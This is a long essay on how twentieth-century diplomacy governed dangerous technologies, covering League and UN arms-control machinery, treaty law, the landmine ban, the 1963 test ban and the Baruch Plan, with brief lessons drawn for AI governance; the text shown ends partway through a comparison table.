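# How twentieth-century diplomacy tried to govern powerful technologies, and what it implies for AI

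## The security frameworks, the initiatives and what makes a rule binding

International control of military technology is the effort by states to limit by agreement which weapons they build, keep or use. Its modern history begins at The Hague in 1899, where governments renounced three new means of war, including poison gas. Over the next hundred years they negotiated over battleships, bombers, atomic energy, germ weapons, weather modification, blinding lasers and landmines. Some of the talks produced binding treaties, though states later broke several of them, and other talks produced nothing.

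Much of this work took place inside a peace and security framework, meaning the bodies and rules that states use to try to prevent war together. The twentieth century had two such frameworks. The League of Nations began work in 1920, and the United Nations succeeded it after the Second World War.

### Who answers for armaments

In Article 8 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919), the League's founding treaty, members accepted that peace required them to cut armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The Council, a small body built around the main Allied powers, had to draw up plans for the cuts, which each government could adopt or reject. A limit became binding only when a government adopted it, and the government then needed the Council's agreement to exceed it. Members also promised one another "full and frank information" about their forces and about any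 industries they could turn to war production. The promise about industries was an early attempt to deal with dual use, where one technology has both civilian and military uses.

Article 16 required all members to cut off trade and finance at once with any member that went to war in disregard of its duty to submit disputes to peaceful settlement. It also required the Council to recommend what armed forces each should contribute. These penalties applied only to war, so a state that built more weapons than it had promised faced no automatic sanction. The harshest penalty it faced under the Covenant was expulsion by vote of the Council. Article 5 also required all members present to agree to nearly every substantive decision, so any one of them could block it.

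The Allies told Germany that its own disarmament would "facilitate and hasten" a general reduction in arms, according to *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the US State Department's annotated edition. This gave the world reason to expect one, but the general reduction never came.

The drafters of the United Nations Charter used the Covenant as a template, as Dorn (2008) shows in *The League Covenant and the UN Charter*, but they divided the work differently. Under Article 11, the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, may consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations. The Security Council, which now has fifteen members, carries "primary responsibility" for peace. Article 26 makes it responsible for planning a system to regulate armaments, with help from the Military Staff Committee, which Article 47 forms from the chiefs of staff of the five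 permanent members. The plans go to all UN members as proposals, much as the League's did.

The Security Council's real power comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which all members agree to carry out its decisions, and from Chapter VII. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may order members to break economic relations with a state (Article 41) or use force (Article 42), for which members are to keep air-force contingents ready (Article 45). The Council can therefore impose an arms limit on a state that never signed one, as it did on Iraq in 1991.

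The Security Council can do so only if its five permanent members allow it. Substantive decisions need nine votes, and Article 27 requires that these include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia in the Soviet Union's seat, the United Kingdom and the United States), which gives each of the five a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but no such duty applies under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The Charter thus reduced the number of states that could block a decision from all of them to five, including those with the most weapons to limit.

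### Security business and other business

Governments have also made rules for technology for reasons that have little to do with war. They founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 because new telegraph lines needed cross-border agreements, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The Covenant dealt with commerce, transit and disease in a separate article. The Charter gives economic, social and health questions to an Economic and Social Council of 54 members, which decides by simple majority, with no vetoes. The council can commission studies, draft conventions and coordinate specialised agencies, but it cannot order sanctions.

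Treating a technology as a security matter therefore changes who decides, what they can do about a refusal, and what a state risks by keeping its word. A government that adopts a common telegraph standard loses little if a neighbour is slow to follow, but one that scraps a weapon while a rival secretly keeps one may lose a war. Security negotiators therefore care a great deal about verification, the means of finding out whether others are keeping an agreement, but military secrecy makes it hard to grant.

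The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) codifies the rules for making and ending treaties. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a serious breach, the others must ordinarily act unanimously, though a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. But if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as in the textbook example of disarmament, any of the other parties may suspend its own obligations.

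A technology's properties don't determine whether it is treated as peaceful or military. Atomic energy was used both to generate electricity and as a weapon, and Röhrlich observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended. Negotiators set that boundary where enough states would accept it.

### One rule from proposal to withdrawal

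The 1997 landmine ban has now gone through every stage a treaty can, including withdrawals. The text, which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes, forbids states to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy their stockpiles.

In October 1996 a conference in Ottawa issued a declaration calling for a ban on anti-personnel mines, and in December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue one. The negotiations took place outside any UN forum (Casey-Maslen 2010). According to a chronology on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, Germany hosted a meeting on verification in April 1997, and in June 154 countries met in Brussels, where 97 governments called for formal negotiations based on an Austrian draft. On 18 September, 89 states adopted the text in Oslo. Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state to it. Under the Vienna Convention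 on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the states present choose another rule by the same majority.

Governments from 122 countries signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in Ottawa in December 1997, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page from Cambodia's mine-clearance agency, CMAC. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet oblige a state to carry out its terms. The signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join.

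**Ratification** is the formal act by which a signatory accepts a treaty's obligations, usually after approval at home. The time between signing and ratifying varies widely. Canada and Ireland did both on the same day, while the Marshall Islands signed in December 1997 and ratified in March 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank. Some signatories never ratify. President Woodrow Wilson campaigned at home for the League of Nations, but the United States refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles and stayed out of the League, according to Facing History's *The League of Nations*. A state that did not sign may accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

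A state joining a treaty may make a **reservation**, a declaration that part of the treaty will not apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The mine ban treaty forbids all reservations, but Canada attached an "understanding" that its soldiers could take part in operations alongside forces that use mines without this counting as assisting a banned activity. Australia and the Czech Republic made similar statements. Under the Vienna Convention, a statement can be a reservation "however phrased or named", so it is open to argument whether these statements interpret the ban on assistance or narrow it.

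**Entry into force.** A treaty becomes binding when the conditions it sets are met. The mine ban treaty needed forty ratifications and took effect on 1 March 1999. States that join later are bound after about six months. Lebanon, for example, acceded on 1 May 2026 and became bound on 1 November. Once bound, a state must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Duties under the mine ban treaty include destroying stockpiles within four years and clearing mined areas within ten.

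**Withdrawal.** A state can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must then give twelve months' notice. The Mine Ban Treaty's exit clause requires six months' notice. Estonia notified the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records), the other parties and the members of the Security Council on 27 June 2025 (Estonia, 2025), and its withdrawal took effect on 27 December. Latvia and Lithuania left the same day, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that the treaty had 166 parties before they left.

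Ukraine could not use this route, because a state cannot leave the treaty during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, invoking the Vienna Convention. The other parties replied in December that the mine ban "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The Vienna Convention prescribes notice, three months for objections, negotiation and, after a further year, conciliation for such disputes, but none of these steps can compel a government at war to give up a weapon.

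### Other instruments and their force

Several of the documents discussed here were not treaties. A General Assembly resolution, such as the one of December 1996, is only a recommendation, even when nearly every state votes for it. It can show where opinion stands and push governments towards a negotiation, but it has no further legal effect on weapons. A Security Council decision under Chapter VII, by contrast, binds the state concerned whether or not it agrees.

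Declarations are harder to classify. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word to show that they do not mean to be bound, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But Britain and China made their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong a binding treaty, and the Hague declarations of 1899 were treaties too. A declaration is binding if the parties intended it to create legal obligations. The Brussels Declaration of June 1997 committed its signatories to negotiating a ban on anti-personnel mines but did not require them to remove or destroy any.

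A voluntary pledge is usually weaker still, though some, such as Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal, count as legally binding. The United States never joined the mine ban, but for years it voluntarily followed much of it. By Abramson's account, it produced no new mines, used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and in 2024 made an exception for Ukraine to its policy against transferring them. In a memo on 2 December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive 2022 policy. He did not have to notify any other government or give it reasons. Estonia reversed its position just as completely, but it had to notify every party to the treaty and remain bound for six months. When a treaty has a workable exit clause, that delay and publicity are a large part of what "binding" means in practice.

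### The initiatives

The table lists sixteen attempts to govern a technology. "Inspected" means that inspectors routinely visit sites under the treaty. Years are those of signature, or of negotiation if nothing was signed.

| Year | Initiative | Technology | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague declarations | Bombs from balloons, gas shells, expanding bullets | First Hague Peace Conference | Binding without inspection |
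| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Washington conference of naval powers | Binding without inspection |
| 1923 | Hague air warfare rules | Military aircraft, wartime radio | Commission of jurists at The Hague | No agreement; governments never adopted the draft |
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Use of gas and germ weapons | League conference on the arms trade | Binding without inspection |
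| 1932–34 | World Disarmament Conference | Bombers, tanks, heavy guns and more | League of Nations | No agreement |
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | Atomic energy | UN Atomic Energy Commission | No agreement |
| 1956 | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Civilian nuclear material | Conference at UN headquarters | Binding and inspected |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests except underground | US, Soviet and British talks in Moscow | Binding without inspection |
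| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons | Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Geneva | Binding and inspected, for states without the weapons |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Geneva | Binding without inspection |
| 1977 | Environmental Modification Convention | Weather and environmental modification for hostile use | Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Geneva | Binding without inspection |
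| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | US–Soviet talks | Binding and inspected |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | Binding and inspected |
| 1995 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Lasers designed to blind | Review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Binding without inspection |
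| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear test explosions | Conference on Disarmament, then General Assembly | Signed, but not in force |
| 1997 | Mine ban | Anti-personnel mines | Ottawa Process | Binding without regular inspection; parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission |

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, so the share of successes means little. The dates are more informative, as all four treaties with regular inspection came after 1945. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, also sees a change of aim at that point. Earlier agreements mostly restricted wartime conduct, with the Washington treaty as a partial exception, but nuclear weapons persuaded governments that they also had to control the spread of a technology in peacetime.

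Writers on AI turned to this history because they face a similar task and have few other precedents. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA before the US Senate as a model of successful regulation. Trager argues that governments meet the same obstacles with each dangerous technology and should stop starting from scratch every time. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the more cautious reason that people already justify proposals for AI by analogy, so someone should check whether the analogies hold.

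## What put a technology on the diplomatic agenda

Governments began serious talks about nuclear testing after one test did far more damage than its designers had planned. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. The designers had miscalculated the power of a new kind of fuel, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. They expected an explosion equal to six or seven million tons of TNT and got fifteen million.

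Radioactive debris fell over roughly 7,000 square miles. On Rongelap Atoll, powder began to fall about five hours after the explosion. Many islanders took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* estimates that 665 Marshall Islanders received too much radiation. The debris also reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles east of the test site. One of its 23 crew members later died.

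The boat's catch brought the contamination to Japan. A local health department called in Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, and Japanese scientists were soon checking tuna for radiation. The historian Higuchi told Distillations magazine that Bravo made people realise they could encounter contamination through food, water and air, far from any target. The English word for the debris, "fallout", entered common use at the same time.

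### From fallout to a moratorium

On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. In May President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that a moratorium might help, because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (quoted from declassified records in Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme and wanted to keep testing, and nothing came of the idea.

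The commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued testing would cause more cancer deaths, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons, answered that smoking shortened lives far more. Both could have been right, since a very small risk to each person can cause many deaths in a large population. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, but campaigners at the time had no such figure.

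Protest alone did not slow the testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing if the other two did. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to start one. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick, but his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked colleagues whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

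Government scientists made it easier for Eisenhower to pursue a ban on nuclear tests. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead, and that monitoring was feasible. Experts from eight countries then met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year once treaty talks began in October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests before the deadline. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the moratorium that followed held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

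### What instruments could detect from a distance

Atmospheric tests were fairly easy to detect. The Geneva experts concluded that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could pick up debris from a one-kiloton explosion (a thousand tons of TNT) within 5 to 20 days, according to the CIA's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. If the rough location was known, aircraft could collect samples sooner and determine when and where the explosion happened. Underwater explosions sent detectable sound waves across the oceans.

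A bomb buried deep enough releases no debris, so outsiders can detect it only by the tremor it causes. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in September 1957. Public pressure helped to produce this kind of test, which was the hardest to police. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that concern about fallout encouraged the development of the technique.

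Monitors had to detect a tremor and then tell whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. The experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it fall at some. The experts proposed about 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The remaining 10 per cent would need inspection. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the American side estimated 100.

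In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new underground tests had shown that identifying underground explosions was much harder than the experts had believed. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that in the Soviet Union and China alone, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at approximately zero. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

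Seismologists from both sides met again in late 1959 and could not agree even on what the existing data showed. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas they used to relate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the two formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this difference greatly changes how many earthquakes are at least as strong as the test. The Americans calculated 25,000 a year, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

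Every scientist at the meeting sided with his own government, and the data were too thin to rule out either side's interpretation. Bethe wanted a test ban, yet he helped present the cavity theory, which made a ban harder to achieve. Barth found no instructions telling the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

### The quarrel over inspections

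The United States and Britain wanted on-site inspections of the places where suspicious tremors occurred. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections instead, and the two sides spent the next four years arguing about the number.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
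|---|---|---|
| 1959 | About 100 a year under discussion in Washington | A small number, unspecified |
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Limited treaty without inspections | None |

Most of these figures come from Burr and Montford, but the offer of seven comes from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The American figure of 20 was a fifth of the unidentified Soviet tremors above a set magnitude expected each year. American demands fell partly because better data reduced the estimated number of such tremors. By early 1963 President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

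A misunderstanding made matters worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted an offer of two to four inspections that he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had made in conversation. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection unnecessary and had accepted two or three only to get an agreement, and he did not raise his offer.

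Burr and Montford doubt that closing the small remaining gap, between three and five inspections, would have produced a treaty. The two sides had not agreed how inspections would work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, opposed a complete ban. Khrushchev also had reason to suspect spying. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". Even two or three inspections would have been enough to reveal some of that weakness.

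### The treaty of 1963 and the tests it allowed

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of the need for progress on arms control. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections when the American envoy, Averell Harriman, reached Moscow on 15 July. The negotiators turned to a Western draft from 1962 and finished in ten days.

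The three powers signed the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear test that spreads debris beyond the testing state's borders. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty contains no verification provisions, and each government relied on its own remote sensing equipment, known as national technical means.

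Leaving underground tests out of the ban ended the argument over inspectors and let weapons development continue. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had advised Kennedy that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The ban was also easy to check, because the tests the public most wanted to stop released dangerous debris that made them the easiest for governments to detect from abroad.

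Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, two scholars quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response" to public and scientific concern. The records partly support them. American leaders worried constantly about world opinion, and in 1962 Kennedy wanted a Nevada test moved to the end of its series because he feared photographs of the mushroom cloud. The treaty's terms also closely match the complaint about fallout.

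Alarm about fallout probably kept a test ban on the agenda and shaped the treaty, but it does not explain why the two sides agreed in 1963. The Western powers had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and Khrushchev refused each time, even though more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. It is uncertain why he changed his mind. Harriman thought he wanted to isolate China, which was about to become a nuclear power and would not sign. Kennedy also wanted to restrain China, and feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Rivalry with China thus helped to bring the two sides together.

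American, British and Soviet atmospheric testing stopped, which benefited public health. France and China never signed the test ban treaty. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China continued until 1980. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing more powerful underground tests in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

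By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, but states did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996. Better detection had removed one objection, but militaries still wanted to test, and most of the fallout that had alarmed the public was gone.

### What the scientists achieved

Scientists began warning governments before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about the danger of an arms race. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck, predicted an arms race and urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb over uninhabited land before using it on Japan. The United States bombed Hiroshima two months later.

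By the end of 1945, scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that technical experts had considerable power to shape proposals but could be dismissed by opponents as politically naive. J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, led the consultants whose work became the basis of the American plan.

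Bravo gave the movement a new cause. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs could end human life and urging governments to settle disputes peacefully. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, a private meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, named after the Canadian village where it was held.

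Pugwash's influence on the test ban talks is easiest to trace in the proposal to monitor tests with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Three American and three Soviet scientists endorsed the idea at Pugwash's London meeting in September 1962. Khrushchev cited their agreement to Kennedy, and Soviet diplomats proposed the stations in Geneva. Kennedy replied that none of the Americans had represented the government and "none were seismologists". The two governments later discussed possible sites, but the final treaty did not include black boxes. Pugwash had changed what the diplomats discussed, but this episode does not show that it brought about the agreement.

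Pauling also had direct access to Khrushchev. In a December 1961 letter, held by Oregon State University, he suggested inviting Western seismologists to work with Soviet ones. When an American seismologist tried to meet his Soviet counterparts during the 1963 Moscow talks, his hosts said none were available. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had a clearer influence. He met Khrushchev secretly several times to help break the deadlock over inspections, and Kennedy used some of his phrases in a conciliatory speech in June 1963, which Khrushchev praised warmly.

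Bethe and the other official advisers probably had more effect than the campaigners, since Eisenhower acted within a day of the Geneva experts' report. But Romney, Latter and Teller were scientists too, and their work strengthened the case against a complete ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for a similar role for AI researchers, who can also expect to find colleagues on both sides.

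### Whether it takes a disaster

Hiroshima was a far worse disaster than Bravo. Scientists were organised and public interest was strong, yet the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed within months. Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust and conflicting interests between the United States and the Soviet Union created several obstacles, any one of which would have been enough to stop it. In October 1961, an alarmed UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to test a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it anyway. The United States resumed atmospheric testing six months later.

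States have also acted without a disaster. By the end of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had outlined a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had deployed any, and they wrote it into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In 1959 they had already agreed to keep Antarctica demilitarised, and in 1995 governments banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them widely. In these cases the parties had few or no weapons to give up.

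A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. The Bravo test made it harder for governments to refuse to talk, but they still needed a limit that each could check and accept. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. In that case, the orbital weapons ban may be a better guide than the test ban, but it worked because neither side yet depended on what it was giving up.

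## Plans to put aircraft and atomic energy under international authority

The test ban left every government in charge of its own bombs and laboratories. Before that, governments had twice considered a far more ambitious arrangement, in which an international body would own or run a dangerous technology. A state can't misuse bombers or reactors it doesn't have, so inspectors would have much less to check. But the international body would be very powerful, and governments would have to trust whoever controlled it.

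### Bombers, airliners and the League

Fear of bombing spread through Europe in the 1920s and 1930s as aircraft improved. A ban on bombers alone would not have removed the danger, because an air force could convert airliners to carry bombs. If every country had scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners might have had the strongest force. The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force, but Germany had a large civil airline, and the German Junkers Ju 52 later served as both an airliner and a bomber.

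In February 1932 the French war minister, André Tardieu, presented a plan to the League's disarmament conference in Geneva. States would place their heavy bombers at the League's disposal and accept international control of large civil aircraft. The League would also have its own force to use against an aggressor. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) describes proposals from the same period for the League to run both an airline and an air force, leaving states with only light aircraft.

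Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* explains that supporters of these plans believed that nobody could stop the spread of aviation but that international officials and aviators could direct it. They expected civil air routes to bind countries together through trade, but the plans were not pacifist, as they also relied on an international bomber force to deter aggressors. Under the League's rules, however, nearly any member could block a decision, so a country that gave up its bombers could not count on the League to use them in its defence. The conference did not adopt the French plan or any other.

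In November 1944, governments met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own and operate the airlines on the main routes between countries, but the conference rejected the proposal. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to compete. The delegates instead created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards but owns no airline.

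The idea of an international air force survived in weaker form in Article 45 of the UN Charter, which called for air contingents. Zaidi links these contingents to the earlier proposals. Even they were never set up, and the UN never had an air force.

After August 1945, the same internationalist hopes shifted to atomic energy. It was in one respect easier to put under common ownership than aviation, because so little of it existed. Airlines in 1932 had shareholders, routes and subsidies, whereas in early 1946 the US government owned the only large atomic plants and nobody was selling electricity from a reactor. AI is closer to aviation in this respect because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, private companies develop most of it and it already has uses across the economy.

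### The commission and its task

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science with any country that would do the same. They would hold back industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much of it would also help a country make bombs. They proposed a UN commission that would work "by separate stages".

The Soviet Union agreed in Moscow the next month. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), it accepted the American wish to proceed in stages mainly in return for Western agreement that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stages and the veto later became two of the main obstacles to an agreement.

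On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission by its first resolution, known as 1(I), without a dissenting vote. The commission had twelve members. Its job was to make proposals for:

- exchanging basic scientific information for peaceful purposes
- controlling atomic energy so that states used it only peacefully
- eliminating atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals
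- protecting states that complied, through inspection and other safeguards, against those that did not

The resolution did not settle whether states would have to destroy their bombs before or after the safeguards were working.

### Why inspection alone would not be enough

The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare the American position. The committee recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the board's leading physicist. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared in March 1946.

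The consultants rejected an obvious solution, which was to let each country run its own atomic industry, ban it from making bombs and send inspectors to check. They had several connected reasons, which Wu sets out in detail.

Plans to put atomic energy under international authority started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, and most of the steps from the mine onwards are the same for both purposes. Inspectors would have to follow the material through every plant, because a government could divert it at any point. They would often see nothing illegal and would have to guess the owners' intentions.

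The consultants also doubted that an inspectorate would work. The technology was changing quickly, so inspectors who did no research of their own would miss new ways to cheat. Talented scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. The consultants expected large numbers of foreign inspectors to cause friction everywhere and to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's most fundamental objection was that inspection would leave national rivalry in place. If countries could legally run plants only a few steps from making bombs, each would worry that another was about to take those steps, and that fear would be a reason to start a secret programme.

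The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous activity, including mining, separating bomb-grade uranium and making plutonium in reactors. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to judge its intentions. Other governments would learn of the violation long before the country had a bomb.

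The Authority would also do research, including on weapons, to keep up with the field and attract good scientists. Its plants would be spread among countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. The other members could go to war with it before then. Lilienthal accepted that this was a warning system and could not guarantee security.

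The plan had technical weaknesses. The consultants wanted to leave safer work, such as small research reactors and some power stations, under national control. This depended on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope (a variant of the same element) to make it unsuitable for bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report appeared, and it never proved workable. The consultants also believed uranium deposits were rare enough to control, but prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it.

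The plan would still have required some inspection to find hidden mines and plants. James Conant, a chemist on Acheson's committee, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the consultants had played down this need. Another member, John McCloy, wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson replied that a plan for atomic energy could not solve the basic political problems between the United States and the Soviet Union.

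### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the UN. Congress, which feared that the government would give away atomic secrets, trusted Baruch. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and made three important changes.

Baruch dropped international ownership of mines. A mining engineer on his team doubted that the Authority could manage them all, and mining executives lobbied against it. Instead, he spoke of "dominion" over raw materials, which would leave companies or governments to do the mining under the Authority's control.

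Baruch also added penalties. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing an atomic bomb. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto that punishment.

The last demand reversed American policy. During the UN Charter negotiations, the United States had supported the veto because it did not want others to order its forces into action. Baruch thought the bomb had changed matters because the warning time would be three months to a year, which left no time for long debate. He had also wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes refused. Wu suggests that strict penalties may have been Baruch's substitute.

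Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the penalties. Several critics argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if the Soviet Union seized the Authority's plants, the other powers would have to decide whether to fight, and a Soviet veto could not stop them. I find this persuasive, since a vote would not have made a war against a great power any easier. Baruch's demand therefore offered little extra security, and it let Soviet diplomats attack the plan as an assault on the UN Charter without discussing inspection. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought it allowed them to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

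Baruch presented his plan at the commission's opening session on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that kept the veto and called for a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy existing bombs within three months and pass domestic laws to punish violators. One committee would then consider how to exchange scientific information, and another how to make sure states complied.

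### Who opens up, who disarms, and in what order

Both plans promised an end to atomic weapons and some form of control, but in the opposite order.

| Step | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Authority surveys raw materials | States ban making and using atomic bombs |
| 2 | The Authority takes control of materials and plants in stages, and the United States releases the information each stage requires | States destroy their bombs within three months (only the United States has any) |
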